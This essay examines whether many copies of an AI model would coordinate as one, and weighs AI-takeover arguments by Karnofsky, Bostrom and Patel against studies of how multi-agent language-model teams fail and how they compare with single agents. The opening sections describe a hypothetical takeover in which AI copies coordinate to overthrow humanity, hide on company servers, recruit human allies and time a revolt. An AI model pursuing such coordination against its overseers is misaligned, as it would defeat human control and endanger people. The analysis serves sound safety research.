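# Coordination failures in multi-agent AI systems and the claim that AI copies would act as one

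## The claim that AI copies would act as one

An AI model is in practice a large computer file, and whoever has the file can run many copies, or instances, of the model at once. Companies already use groups of copies for a single job, with both successes and failures. Some writers on AI takeover, a future in which AI systems take control of the world from humans, assume that thousands or millions of copies would work towards one end with little of the quarrelling, misunderstanding and repeated effort that slow human organisations. If so, a million copies would be much more dangerous than a million equally skilled people.

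### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the argument at length in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He thought AI could pose this danger without being far more intelligent than any person. Earlier writers had mostly imagined an AI with that advantage, which would win by inventing new weapons or manipulating people. Karnofsky supposed that AIs were about as capable as a skilled person working remotely from a computer, and asked how many there could be.

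Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level model would take 10^30 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or roughly 300 million years. So a company that used as much computing to run the model as it had used to train it could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, over a hundred times the US armed forces with their reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treated this figure as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

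The result depends on training a model taking vastly more computing power than running it. One reader of the same post on the discussion forum LessWrong was suspicious of that gap and checked it another way. Developers mostly show a language model each piece of its training text once. By the reader's rule of thumb, using the same computing power to run the model would therefore produce about as much text as it read in training, which might be a good part of the internet, give or take a factor of ten. The reader came to agree with Karnofsky, but expected the gap to level off as developers ran short of new text.

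*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, gives an estimate for existing hardware. It puts the output of OpenAI's GPT-5 at around 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. The number of workers this represents depends on how many tokens correspond to a person's daily work. If a person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, it is 80 million. Based on the number of tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks of known length, it is between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and only for tasks that AI could already do. The size of the population is therefore very uncertain, but by late 2025 a population in the millions was at least plausible.

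Karnofsky starts by asking the reader to assume that humans build AI systems that, for whatever reason, "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". He admits in a footnote that he gives no detail on how they would coordinate, beyond suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to one another.

Karnofsky's argument still depends heavily on the premise. He considers the objection that humans could switch off the servers, and replies that a large population of AIs could probably find somewhere safe to run by recruiting human allies or faking normal work on a company's machines. He adds that this becomes easier if the AIs that humans rely on for help are in on the plan. Another objection is that many companies and governments would have their own AIs, which would hold each other in check. He answers that "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans".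 That comparison only makes sense if AIs with different owners are all on the same side. The AIs would also need to coordinate the timing of a revolt. Karnofsky compares them to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids isolated and hopeless attacks until it sees a chance to act together.

Numbers and speed of growth matter more in earning money, doing research and writing software. Such work often splits into pieces that need little contact with each other, so more copies can make up for poor coordination. If poor coordination wasted nine-tenths of everything the 300 million copies did, the rest would still equal the work of 30 million, more than ten times the number of people in the US armed forces. But adding copies makes a secret plan harder to hide, because a blunder by any one of them can expose it. Karnofsky's case for the AIs' resources therefore holds even if they coordinate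 badly, while his case for their secrecy, timing and unity across owners does not obviously hold.

Some of Karnofsky's readers questioned the premise that the AIs would coordinate. One said that they would have to want to coordinate, be willing to, and be able to, and added that whatever helps AIs find and trust each other tends to help their overseers too, who could read their messages or pose as an AI and ask about the plans. In the LessWrong discussion, another reader wondered whether a million copies were really just one AI, since they could instantly share all they knew, while another thought that coordinating billions of AIs would be hard and would take some kind of AI government. Karnofsky answered that whether such AIs would share enough goals to team up was a separate question from the one in his post. He added that he would feel "extremely nervous" if the main argument against catastrophe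 were that they would not team up.

### Bostrom's copy clan

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had given a reason to expect unity some years earlier, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It appears in his list of ten advantages of digital minds, which the research group AI Impacts reprints as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Bostrom writes that human groups are full of inefficiencies because it is nearly impossible to give all the members of a large group the same purpose. He says that a "copy clan", "a group of identical or almost identical programs sharing a common ...", would avoid such coordination problems.

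Bostrom's claim is narrower than it may look. It concerns problems that arise because people want different things, such as employees shirking or departments guarding their budgets. He also makes the common goal part of his definition of a copy clan, rather than deriving it from the fact that the programs are identical. Actors with a common goal can still fail to align their behaviour to reach it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) calls miscoordination.

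Bostrom discusses knowledge separately, under the heading of memory sharing. A billion copies of a program could synchronise their databases periodically, so that each would have whatever information any copy had learned in the previous hour. He notes that this requires a standard format for memories. Whether present systems can share memories in a similar way depends on how people build them.

### What copies share and what they do not

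The AI systems discussed here are language models, programs that take in text and produce text. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they have the same skills, general knowledge and dispositions, such as how readily they guess instead of asking or how they react to an order that seems wrong. Two copies given the same text will respond in much the same way, though rarely word for word, because the software usually picks among likely words partly at random.

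The copies do not share context, the text that each copy can currently see. A copy's context includes its instructions, the messages and files it has read, and the record of its own earlier steps. Apart from what training left in the weights, a copy has no other information about its task. The weights normally stay fixed while a copy works, so a lesson that one copy picks up does not reach another unless somebody writes it down where the other will read it.

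An agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools, such as a command line, a browser or a messaging channel. It issues a command, receives the result in its context, and chooses the next step. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that people set to work on a task together or alongside one another. Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents, and combines what they return. The scaffold is the human-written prompts and code that fix each agent's role, tools and communication channels. Bengio and colleagues use "scaffold" more loosely, for any software that helps a model with a task, even a calculator. A handoff is the passing of work or information from one agent to another, and the recipient gets only what the sender puts into the message or file.

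In one current product, copies of the same AI model coordinate much as a team of human programmers does. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of its programming tool in which one copy of Claude acts as lead and starts others as "teammates". Each teammate has its own context. It loads the same general project notes as the lead and receives a prompt the lead writes for it, but it does not receive the lead's conversation with the user. Teammates can message one another by name and claim jobs from a shared list, which the software locks briefly so that no two of them take the same job. Anthropic warns that two teammates who edit the same file will overwrite each other's work, and that teammates sometimes fail to mark a job as finished, which delays any others waiting for it. It recommends starting with three to five teammates, and using a single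 session when the steps depend heavily on each other.

Suppose a hotel in Leeds asks for a booking system. The orchestrator assigns the booking form to copy A and the calendar to copy B. The owner mentioned earlier that guests write the day before the month. The orchestrator includes this in A's instructions, since it clearly applies to the form, but leaves it out of B's. Each half works when tested alone, but when a guest books for 03/04, meaning 3 April, the calendar reserves a room for 4 March.

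The weights didn't cause the mistake. B has the same skill as A and would have done the right thing if told. Having the same weights may even help, because if neither copy had heard about the guests' habit, both would probably have chosen the same date format, more reliably than two programmers who had never met. Both copies were also trying to build the same working system. A could have fixed the problem by telling B about the habit in one sentence, but A had no reason to think B didn't know, and B had no reason to ask.

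### Three versions of the claim

"AI copies would act as one" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

The claim that AI copies would act as one can mean that they share goals. Identical weights make this likely in some sense, but a goal can refer to whoever holds it. A commenter on Karnofsky's post gave a human example in which Alice and Bob both have human values, but Alice cares more about Alice and Bob more about Bob. Similarly, two copies that each aim to complete "my task" may compete for the same computer even though they are alike in every respect. Evidence against shared goals would be a pattern of copies backing different outcomes when given the same information, or of one copy obstructing another for the sake of its own assignment. The muddle at the hotel would not count as such evidence. Shared goals are also no threat to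 anyone if the goal is to do what the user asked, since a takeover requires copies to share an aim opposed to human interests.

The claim can also mean that copies coordinate better than humans do. A list of failures by AI teams cannot refute this without some idea of how people would have done. It would count against the claim if groups of people lost less performance than groups of copies on the same task, with the same information split up in the same way. Speed complicates the comparison, because a team of copies may coordinate badly, doing half its work twice, and still finish in an hour what takes people a week. The scaffold complicates it too, because a team may do poorly when a human programmer has imposed a bad division of labour. Teams that were free to arrange their own work are therefore better evidence about the copies themselves.

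The most ambitious reading is that copies form a seamless collective, which acts on one plan and loses almost nothing to communication, conflict or duplicated work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described something close to this in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). Patel imagines a Google run by copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central "mega-Sundar" sends out specialised copies and later reabsorbs what they have learned. Every employee pursues only the firm's aims. The copies exchange the model's internal numerical states instead of written messages, so there is "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Patel gave only a 25% chance that such firms will work roughly this way, and he was writing about future systems that can do nearly anything a person can. In a footnote, he also makes a case for keeping messages short and in discrete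 symbols, since having to compress a thought can improve it.

This is the easiest of the three readings to test. A seamless group should never do worse than a single agent with the same information and computing budget, because it could always give the whole job to one member. If a group of copies regularly does worse than that agent, it is not a seamless group, whatever its members' goals. That result would be conclusive only for the model and scaffold tested. It would apply to Patel's future firms only to the extent that the cause of the shortfall is likely to persist as models and the channels between them improve. Karnofsky's argument is harder to refute this way because it requires only that very many AIs coordinate well enough to hide a plan and carry it out.

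## Fourteen ways agent teams failed in 1,642 recorded runs

Developers began building teams of language model agents in 2023, and by 2025 there were enough for researchers to study how they failed. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected transcripts of such teams and sorted their failures into fourteen modes. The members of each team were copies of a single model, but the scaffold gave each a different job. The models are now old, so the results are best read as history. But later researchers still use the categories, and the transcripts show in detail how copies of one model can fail to work together.

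### How the researchers labelled the runs

The runs came from seven open-source frameworks for building agent teams. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. In HyperAgent, a planner directs a navigator that searches the code, an editor that changes it and an executor that runs it. AG2 is a general toolkit, which the researchers used mainly for maths problems. For AppWorld, a set of imitation apps and websites, they built their own team, in which a supervisor directs one agent for each service, such as Gmail or Spotify. Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose assistants.

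Six experts read about 150 runs, from every framework except Magentic-One and OpenManus, without a list of failures to look for. They wrote down whatever went wrong, compared notes and gradually grouped similar problems. Each spent more than 20 hours on this, or about 50 minutes a run if they divided the runs evenly. That is not long for transcripts that averaged over 15,000 lines.

Three of the annotators then labelled the same runs separately to see whether they agreed. Most failure modes are absent from most runs, so two people who nearly always answered "absent" would often agree even if they hadn't read the runs. The researchers therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of zero means agreement is no better than chance, and one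 means it is perfect. If two annotators each marked a failure as present in 10% of runs, they would agree by chance in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of runs, and a kappa of 0.88 would mean that they actually agreed in about 98%.

The first attempt, on five runs, gave a kappa of only 0.24. The annotators then rewrote their definitions, merging some modes and splitting others, and reached 0.92 on five new runs and 0.84 on another five. The paper's headline figure of 0.88 is the average of these two later scores, so it comes from ten runs and three people who had worked out the definitions together. On the two frameworks they had set aside, agreement was 0.79.

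OpenAI's o1 model labelled the rest of the 1,642 runs, using the definitions and some worked examples. The researchers tested it on the last five runs that humans had labelled. Its labels matched the human ones on 94% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the humans had marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported was not in the human labels. A different judge model might also have produced different results. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, compared several models as judges and found that they could give different causes for the same failed run, even with identical inputs and definitions.

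### The fourteen failure modes

Cemri and colleagues put 44.2% of the failures under system design, 32.3% under misalignment between agents, and 23.5% under verification, or checking results. "Misalignment" here means that agents fail to work together properly, not that they have hostile goals.

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | The work breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
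| System design | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| System design | Step repetition | An agent needlessly repeats a finished step | 15.7% |
| System design | Loss of conversation history | Recent context disappears and the work reverts to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| System design | Unawareness of termination conditions | The agents do not recognise that they should stop | 12.4% |
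| Misalignment | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason | 2.2% |
| Misalignment | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent guesses when information is unclear or missing | 6.8% |
| Misalignment | Task derailment | The work drifts away from its objective | 7.4% |
| Misalignment | Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something others need | 0.8% |
| Misalignment | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what another tells it | 1.9% |
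| Misalignment | Mismatch of reasoning and action | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
| Verification | Premature termination | The work ends before it is complete | 6.2% |
| Verification | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| Verification | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but gets the wrong answer | 9.1% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all the failures the model labelled, not of runs. One run can contain several failures, and a successful run can contain some too. The figures come from the latest version of the paper. An early version, based on about 200 runs, had step repetition at 17.1% and role disobedience at 0.5%.

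The mix of runs also affects the shares, because teams that fail more often contribute more labels. For 400 of the runs, the researchers used two open models in ChatDev and MetaGPT. ChatDev teams running on CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023, received 801 labels in about 100 runs. Those running on the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B received 293, so the smaller, weaker model has a large influence on the overall shares.

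Agents rarely left their roles, and teams rarely lost their conversation history. Repeating steps, carrying on past the end of a task and breaking the task's requirements were much more common, and a single agent can fail in all three ways. In one run, the researchers asked ChatDev for a standard version of Wordle with a new word each day. The team wrote a game with a small fixed list of words. The researchers tried again, explicitly ruling out a fixed word bank, but the new program also used one.

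In one AG2 run, the team failed to recognise that its task was over. The maths problem asked about gift bows but left out how much ribbon there was. One agent correctly replied that the problem couldn't be solved without more information. The other told it to continue, and repeated that instruction word for word after each further explanation. The repeated instruction was probably a fixed reply in the scaffold.

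Even the misalignment category contains many failures that a lone agent could commit. In its largest entry, the mismatch of reasoning and action, an agent's actions do not follow from its own reasoning. The modes also overlap. In one HyperAgent run, the navigator worked out the cause of a bug and how to fix it, but sent the planner only the location and text of the code. The researchers classified this as mismatch. In another HyperAgent run, the navigator also thought of a fix and did not mention it to the planner, but they classified that as information withholding. The 0.8% share for withholding is therefore probably too low.

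### Repeated steps and duplicated work

Step repetition is mostly a single agent repeating its own work. In the paper's example, a HyperAgent team was trying to fix a bug in a plotting library. The planner wrote the same analysis twice, and the navigator announced the same search twice. This differs from the duplicated effort that a seamless collective would avoid, in which two copies do the same part of the job because neither knows about the other's work.

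None of the fourteen modes covers duplicated work, and Cemri and colleagues chose to leave out inefficiency that did not affect whether the result was correct. In one AppWorld run, the supervisor and the Spotify agent took ten rounds of conversation to fetch ten songs, one at a time, though the Spotify agent could have fetched them all at once. The taxonomy has no label for this, or for a case where two agents write the same code and then submit a working program. Some of the frameworks also made duplication unlikely. ChatDev's agents, for instance, work in pairs and take turns.

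*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a later taxonomy of teams whose members hold private information, attributes step repetition to a shared process and rules it out when each agent has its own context. That seems too strong, since an agent can repeat steps within its own context. But the paper's view is another reason not to read the 15.7% as a measure of copies interfering with each other.

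Repetition is not always a fault, either. Several of the same researchers later worked with IBM on an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, found step repetition in over 90% of the successful runs that used the model Kimi-K2. They regard it as mostly harmless in this work, because an engineer may need to check the same measurement several times to see whether a repair has worked. In the original study, ChatDev repeated steps in 20% of both its successful and its failed runs.

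How often agents repeat themselves also depends on the framework. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the judge found step repetition in 96 of about 100 ChatDev runs but only 35 of about 100 MetaGPT runs. Step repetition was the most common failure mode in the study, but because of this variation it is weak evidence about whether copies would waste effort by doing the same work.

### The phone agent and the product officer

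Information withholding was rare, but one case clearly shows copies failing to coordinate. In the AppWorld team, the supervisor had the user's login names and passwords, while each service agent had the instructions for its own service. The phone agent found out what format the username had to take but did not tell the supervisor, and the supervisor did not ask. Login attempts failed repeatedly, and the team did not complete the task.

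This resembles the hotel booking system with the muddled dates, except that here there were plenty of signs that something was wrong. The agents could communicate, and the researchers had told the service agents to ask the supervisor for clarification whenever they needed it. Nothing suggests that the phone agent wanted a different outcome. Sharing the supervisor's weights did not make it consider what the supervisor didn't know.

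In ChatDev, the chief product officer agent sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive agent before they had dealt with all the customer's requirements. ChatDev's design let either agent in a conversation end it by writing a set marker, so the product officer was allowed to do this even though it was the chief executive's subordinate.

The researchers rewrote the prompts so that only the more senior agent could end a discussion. The team then completed 11 of 32 small programs (34.4%), such as a chess game and a body mass calculator, up from 8 (25.0%), but this increase could easily be luck. The new prompts also told the testing agent to look for unusual cases, so the improvement may have had little to do with who could end a discussion. A separate workflow change sent programs back for revision until the chief technology officer agent was satisfied, up to a fixed limit, and the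 team completed 13. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems that ChatDev already handled well, the new prompts raised success from 89.6% to 90.3% and the new workflow raised it to 91.5%.

### Whether teamwork was to blame

The teams failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, depending on the framework. These rates include every kind of failure, even those where the model could not do the work, so they are weaker evidence against the claim that AI copies would act as one than they appear. The frameworks also faced different tasks, so their rates are not comparable. ChatDev produced correct programs for only a third of a set of 30 tasks, though some were fairly easy, such as noughts and crosses, chess and Sudoku, which all have many examples online. Its reviewing agents often checked little more than whether the code compiled.

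The study did not run a single agent on the same tasks with the same computing budget, so it cannot show how much of the failure came from working in a team. This comparison matters because agents can fail differently alone and in teams. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), which used Claude Opus 4.8, agents working alone mostly failed by writing code that did not do what the tests required, whereas agents working in parallel often wrote halves that passed their own tests but could not be combined.

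Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not remove the failures. They compare agent teams to human organisations, where capable people can still fail disastrously if the structure is bad. Their main evidence is that changing the team improved results even when the model stayed the same. On a set of school maths problems, a clearer prompt with a checking step raised AG2's score with GPT-4 from 84.75% to 89.75%. Dividing the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier made no significant difference with GPT-4, but raised the score with GPT-4o from 84.25% to 88.83%.

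The study's own data also show that the model matters a great deal. Replacing Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with CodeLlama-7B in the same ChatDev framework raised role disobedience from 4 runs to 45, and loss of conversation history from 1 to 46. The models in the study range from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest, which dates from early 2025. People also wrote the agents' roles and decided which agents could talk to each other. The results are therefore better evidence of how well programmers organised copies of those models than of how copies would organise themselves.

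The fourteen modes also leave out many failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared them with problems recorded on GitHub and found that 63% of the cases were of types not covered by the fourteen, although the fourteen make finer distinctions about coordination. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents working together, found that agents often told each other their plans and then did not follow them, which is not a separate mode among the fourteen.

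### Failures in debate

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) examines another kind of teamwork, in which several agents answer the same question and then try to agree. It covers 7,300 such debates on medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects, mostly with teams of three, five or seven agents. The debating agents ran on models whose weights anyone can download, from the very small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B, and none of these was among the strongest models available at the time.

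In most of the debates, each agent first answered alone and stated its confidence. It then saw the others' answers and reasons and could change its mind, for up to five rounds. If the agents still disagreed, a moderator chose an answer. In some teams, a supervisor instead asked questions and gave guidance during the debate. The final answer was wrong in 3,543 debates, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, did most of the labelling. On a sample of 200 debates, its labels matched those of human annotators fairly well, scoring 0.84 out of 1 for the most detailed categories.

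The problems labelled most often in the failed debates were agents keeping a wrong interpretation after someone had offered a correction (62.1%) and agents agreeing too early (59.6%). Moderator or hierarchy failures appeared in 42.9%. This label covers moderators who chose badly, supervisors who left a conflict unresolved, and unstable coordination, in which the group drifted or flipped between answers. Unstable coordination alone appeared in 26.7% of the failed debates.

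Poor information sharing appeared in only 29 debates, less than 1%. In most of the debates, the agents all had the same question and could read each other's answers and reasons, so they had little to withhold. The low rate therefore does not show that agents are good at sharing what they know.

Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that ended with the right answer. Errors of reasoning appeared in 35% of these, about the same share as in the failed debates. But moderator or hierarchy failures appeared in only 12.0%, against 42.5% of failed debates on the same subjects. The researchers conclude that success depends less on avoiding mistakes than on recovering from them. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because they told the labelling model that something had gone wrong in the failed debates but didn't tell it how the successful ones had ended. Agreement also looks more premature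 to someone who knows the answer was wrong. The researchers draw conclusions only from large gaps.

Despite these failures, discussion usually helped. In debates on the six subjects other than programming, the majority was right at the start 39% of the time, and the final answer was right 56% of the time. The exception was ethics, where accuracy fell from 70.5% to 61.5%. Larger teams did not reliably do better, and they overrode a member who had been right from the start more often, in 17.7% of debates with seven agents compared with 11.4% with three.

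The researchers compared teams that answered the same questions and differed in only one respect. Letting agents look up evidence reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that required facts from several documents. Adding a supervisor made teams less likely to switch between answers but no more likely to answer correctly. Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect.

The study provides less evidence on whether copies of the same model work together better than a mixture of models. Among failed debates, teams of copies had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more failures to recover from a mistake. Pitre and colleagues suggest that copies may coordinate easily but share blind spots, so none of them challenges a false assumption. This is plausible and would matter a great deal for the claim that copies act as one. But the researchers note in an appendix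 that the two kinds of team answered different questions, and for that reason they leave these teams out of their controlled comparisons.

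## Teams against a single agent on the same budget

The transcripts that Cemri and colleagues collected show how agent teams fail, but not whether one agent would have done better. Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT made that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They ran the same models alone and in teams, with the same instructions and tools and, as far as they could, the same amount of computing. The first version covered 180 configurations, each a combination of a model, a set of tasks and a way of organising the agents. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), covers 260, and the larger sample weakened several of the early claims.

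### One model, five arrangements

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to some of the strongest of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main experiments, each team consisted of copies of one model.

The single agent worked through a task step by step, with its whole history in view. In an "independent" team, three agents worked without contact and the scaffold combined their outputs at the end. In a "centralised" team, an orchestrator divided the work among three subagents and reviewed what they returned, for up to five rounds. In a "decentralised" team, three agents with equal roles debated for three rounds. A "hybrid" team had an orchestrator, but its subagents could also send some messages directly to each other.

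The first version used four sets of tasks. Finance Agent has questions that take a financial expert 15 to 30 minutes to answer. BrowseComp-Plus requires information from several websites. WorkBench consists of office tasks such as managing email and calendars, and in PlanCraft the agent crafts objects in the game Minecraft. The later version added SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, and Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks.

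Kim and colleagues report that they matched all systems for reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt, but the match seems to have been loose. The single agent could take at most 10 steps, whereas the three debaters could take 27 in total and the three subagents in a centralised team 45. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the centralised team 27.7. The centralised team also had almost the same success rate as the single agent but less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which could not happen if both had used the same number of tokens. Perhaps the match left out the tokens that agents spent on messages. The teams probably used more computation than the single agent, which makes their losses stronger evidence against teams, and their gains weaker evidence for them, than if the budgets had been equal.

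### Large gains in finance, large losses in Minecraft

The table gives average success rates across the models, with the benchmarks in order of how well the single agent did.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
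| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |

The paper's headline figures of +81% and −70% are relative changes. The first is the centralised team's gain on Finance Agent, and the second is the independent team's loss on PlanCraft. On the other benchmarks, the best team was within about four percentage points of the single agent, in either direction.

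Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the tasks divide. A question about a company splits into independent parts, so one agent can read the news, another the company's official filings, and a third can assess the effect on its operations. In Minecraft, each act of crafting uses up materials and changes what the agent can make next. An agent that takes over halfway needs to know exactly what the others have done, and the team uses much of its budget to pass on that information. The explanation fits, but part of the gain in finance may have arisen because a single agent with only ten steps ran out of them on questions that take an expert up to half an hour.

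On PlanCraft, all four kinds of team did much worse than the single agent, so none of them passed the test for a seamless group. But the scaffold had fixed the number of agents and rounds and divided the steps among the agents, so they could not choose to give one agent the whole task and the entire budget. The result is stronger evidence against these arrangements of copies than against the copies themselves.

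The study also measured duplicated work, which the fourteen failure modes do not cover. It reports "redundancy" of between 41% and 50% in the four kinds of team. In one place, the researchers define this as the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed, which would mean that nearly half the subtasks were done at least twice. In another, they define it as the average similarity of the agents' outputs. Two agents that write about the same company in the same style would score high on this second definition even if they had not repeated any work.

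A smaller experiment on BrowseComp-Plus compared teams of copies with mixed teams. When an orchestrator directed subagents running on a different model, the team scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than a team made up entirely of the stronger of the two models. Most of these pairings combined a strong model with a weak one, so a drop is unsurprising. But one pairing of two strong models, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro directed copies of GPT-5, answered 17% of the questions correctly, while centralised teams of either model alone answered 34% or more. That would fit the idea that copies interpret each other's messages better than different models do, but it is only one pairing on 100 questions. When agents debated as equals, mixing models made little difference.

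### How well the single agent does alone

Kim and colleagues concluded that the single agent's success rate was the best predictor of whether a team would help, and that adding agents was unlikely to improve the result when that rate was above about 45%.

The figure comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 configurations that estimates success from properties of the model, the task and the team. Apart from some smaller terms, the effect of adding agents in this formula is proportional to

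0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when P = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. The threshold is less exact than it sounds, because the 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155.

A more serious problem is that results from the same benchmark tend to resemble one another, so the 260 configurations are not 260 separate pieces of evidence. When the researchers allowed for this, the second number, which makes the benefit of a team shrink as P rises, was no longer statistically significant. Its p-value, the chance of seeing an estimate at least this large if there were no real effect, rose from 0.004 to 0.105. The term for the single agent's success rate on its own remained significant, with p = 0.004. Its coefficient is positive,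 so it means only that systems do well on tasks where a single agent does well. This is a different and much less surprising finding than the 45% ceiling, which Kim and colleagues say it confirms.

The two benchmarks added later provide better evidence for the threshold, which correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of cases. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano fixed 5% of the bugs alone and 35% in its best teams. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 70% alone, 55% in its best team and 30% in an independent team. Each figure rests on only 20 tasks and could be wrong by about 20 percentage points either way. These errors also make the threshold look more accurate, because a model that was unlucky when working alone will seem to gain from a team, and a lucky one will seem to lose. But luck is unlikely to explain differences as large as those for GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.

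Three newer models followed the same pattern on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. The formula was less successful at choosing a structure. It had picked the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations in the original data, but it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would win for all three new models.

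In the journal version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". That seems right, because a success rate depends on the difficulty of the tasks as much as on the model. A better model that can do today's tasks without a team may still benefit from a team on harder tasks.

### What the factor of 17.2 measured

The early version reported a more alarming result, that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. It defined error amplification as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's.

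The figures cannot be ratios of a team's failure rate to the single agent's. On average, the single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time and the independent team 37.0%, so they failed 53.4% and 63.0% of the time, a ratio of 1.18. The centralised team failed 53.7% of the time, a ratio of 1.01. A team that failed every task would have a ratio of only about 1.9 (1 / 0.534).

Simple compounding of errors inside a team, before the final answer, cannot account for the figure of 17.2. Suppose ten agents each do one part of a job, each is wrong 5% of the time, and all the parts must be right. If their errors are independent, the job fails with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, which is eight times the failure rate of one agent doing one part. In general, n agents with independent errors at rate p fail with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is never more than np, so compounding can multiply the failure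 rate by at most the number of agents. The teams in these experiments had three agents, or four with the orchestrator.

The factor of eight comes from the number of parts, whether a team or a single agent does them. A single agent that did all ten parts, with the same 5% chance of error on each, would also fail 40% of the time. A team adds handoffs, and if each of nine handoffs lost something essential 2% of the time, the failure rate would rise from 40% to 50%.

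In the later version, Kim and colleagues distinguish the task-level ratio of failures from trace-level error amplification, which they calculate by analyzing the tokens in the records of each run. The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level measures, so they describe something about the course of the work, not how often the team got the wrong answer. The differences in factual errors were much smaller. Independent teams made 4.6% more factual errors than the single agent, and teams whose members checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer.

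The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 appear in the later version, but their link to performance is weak. In the regression, trace-level amplification has no significant effect on success (p = 0.658), and Kim and colleagues write that differences in efficiency and overhead explain the results better. A related term suggests that structures with high amplification do relatively worse on tasks where the single agent does well. It is significant after allowing for similar results within a benchmark (p = 0.030), but it is not among the three terms that remain significant after a separate correction for testing nineteen effects at once. The researchers also gave each structure a single amplification figure and used it for every model and benchmark. With only five values, the regression can hardly separate error amplification from anything else that differs between the five structures.

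The failure ratio of 1.18 is a better summary of how these independent teams did than the factor of 17.2, and for teams that communicated the ratio was close to 1. The factor of 17.2 is therefore no reason to think that a large group of copies would fail because of its own mistakes.

### How much checking helps

Checking can offset much of the compounding. If a checker finds and corrects 80% of the errors in the ten-part job, each part is wrong 1% of the time, and the whole job fails with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or just under 10%, instead of 40%.

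Whether agents can check that well depends on the set-up. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced mistakes into some agents' responses. Letting each agent challenge the others and adding an inspector to review and correct messages recovered up to 96.4% of the errors. The checking in Kim and colleagues' teams reduced factual errors by only 22.7%. At that rate, the ten-part job would still fail about a third of the time.

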